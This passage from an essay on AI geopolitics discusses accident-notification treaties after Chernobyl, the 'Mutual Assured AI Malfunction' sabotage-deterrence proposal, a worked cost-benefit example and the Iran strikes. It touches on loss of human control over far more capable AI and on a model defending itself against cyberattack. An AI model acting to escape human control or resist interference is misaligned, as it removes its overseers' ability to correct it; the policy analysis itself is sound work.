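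Chernobyl shows that a much worse accident might quickly lead states to agree to warn one another, while leaving control with national governments. Five months after the disaster, states adopted one treaty on notifying others of nuclear accidents and another on helping the victims. The first resembles the US–Chinese incident channel. They did not adopt a general convention on nuclear safety until 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and gives no inspector the power to close a reactor.

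It could also push rivals apart. If American agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of an American company, Beijing might have suspected an attack and hidden its own data centres more carefully. Drafts prepared in advance would help leaders respond more usefully, but the first governments to recover from their fright might still wait to see whether the other side would stop first.

### Restraint by the threat of sabotage

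In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt propose a system of deterrence by sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival approaching a decisive lead could first spy on the rival's project, then disrupt it with covert cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. The three want states to make these steps of escalation clear and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

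The threat of sabotage has to be believable. Suppose a state would lose 50 units if its rival built superintelligence first and 200 if there were a war, and sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the rival. Sabotage would then prevent an average loss of 30, so the state should attempt it only if it thinks the risk of causing a war is below 15 per cent. If the rival spreads its chips among many protected sites and the chance of success falls to 20 per cent, the acceptable risk of war falls to 5 per cent. The rival can therefore weaken the threat by hiding and dispersing its project, which would also make the project harder to inspect.

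Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than deterrence aimed at AI development. A government knows when missiles have landed on its cities, but it might not know whether a rival's large training run will yield a useful product or a decisive weapon. If it waits too long, the rival may already have a model that can defend itself against cyberattack, but acting on every alarming report may start a war over a commercial product.

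Iran is the nearest precedent. The strikes of June 2025 wrecked its enrichment plants, but international inspectors then lost track of its enriched uranium. Sabotage can delay a programme but also destroy the information that others need to judge what remains of it. Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Wang now leads AI work at Meta. According to VOA, he published an essay on 22 November 2026 warning that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of something a thousand times more capable than they are. Deterrence alone cannot remove that danger, because a state that fears sabotage may build the same system more secretly and with less care.

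The threat of attack could make an agreement more attractive. Two governments that both expect to win an AI race will not accept equal limits, but if each thinks the other would wreck its project before it was finished, neither can expect to win. They would then have reason to admit inspectors, who could show that an ordinary training run was not a bid for dominance. Each government would still decide for itself whether the inspectors' evidence justified an attack.
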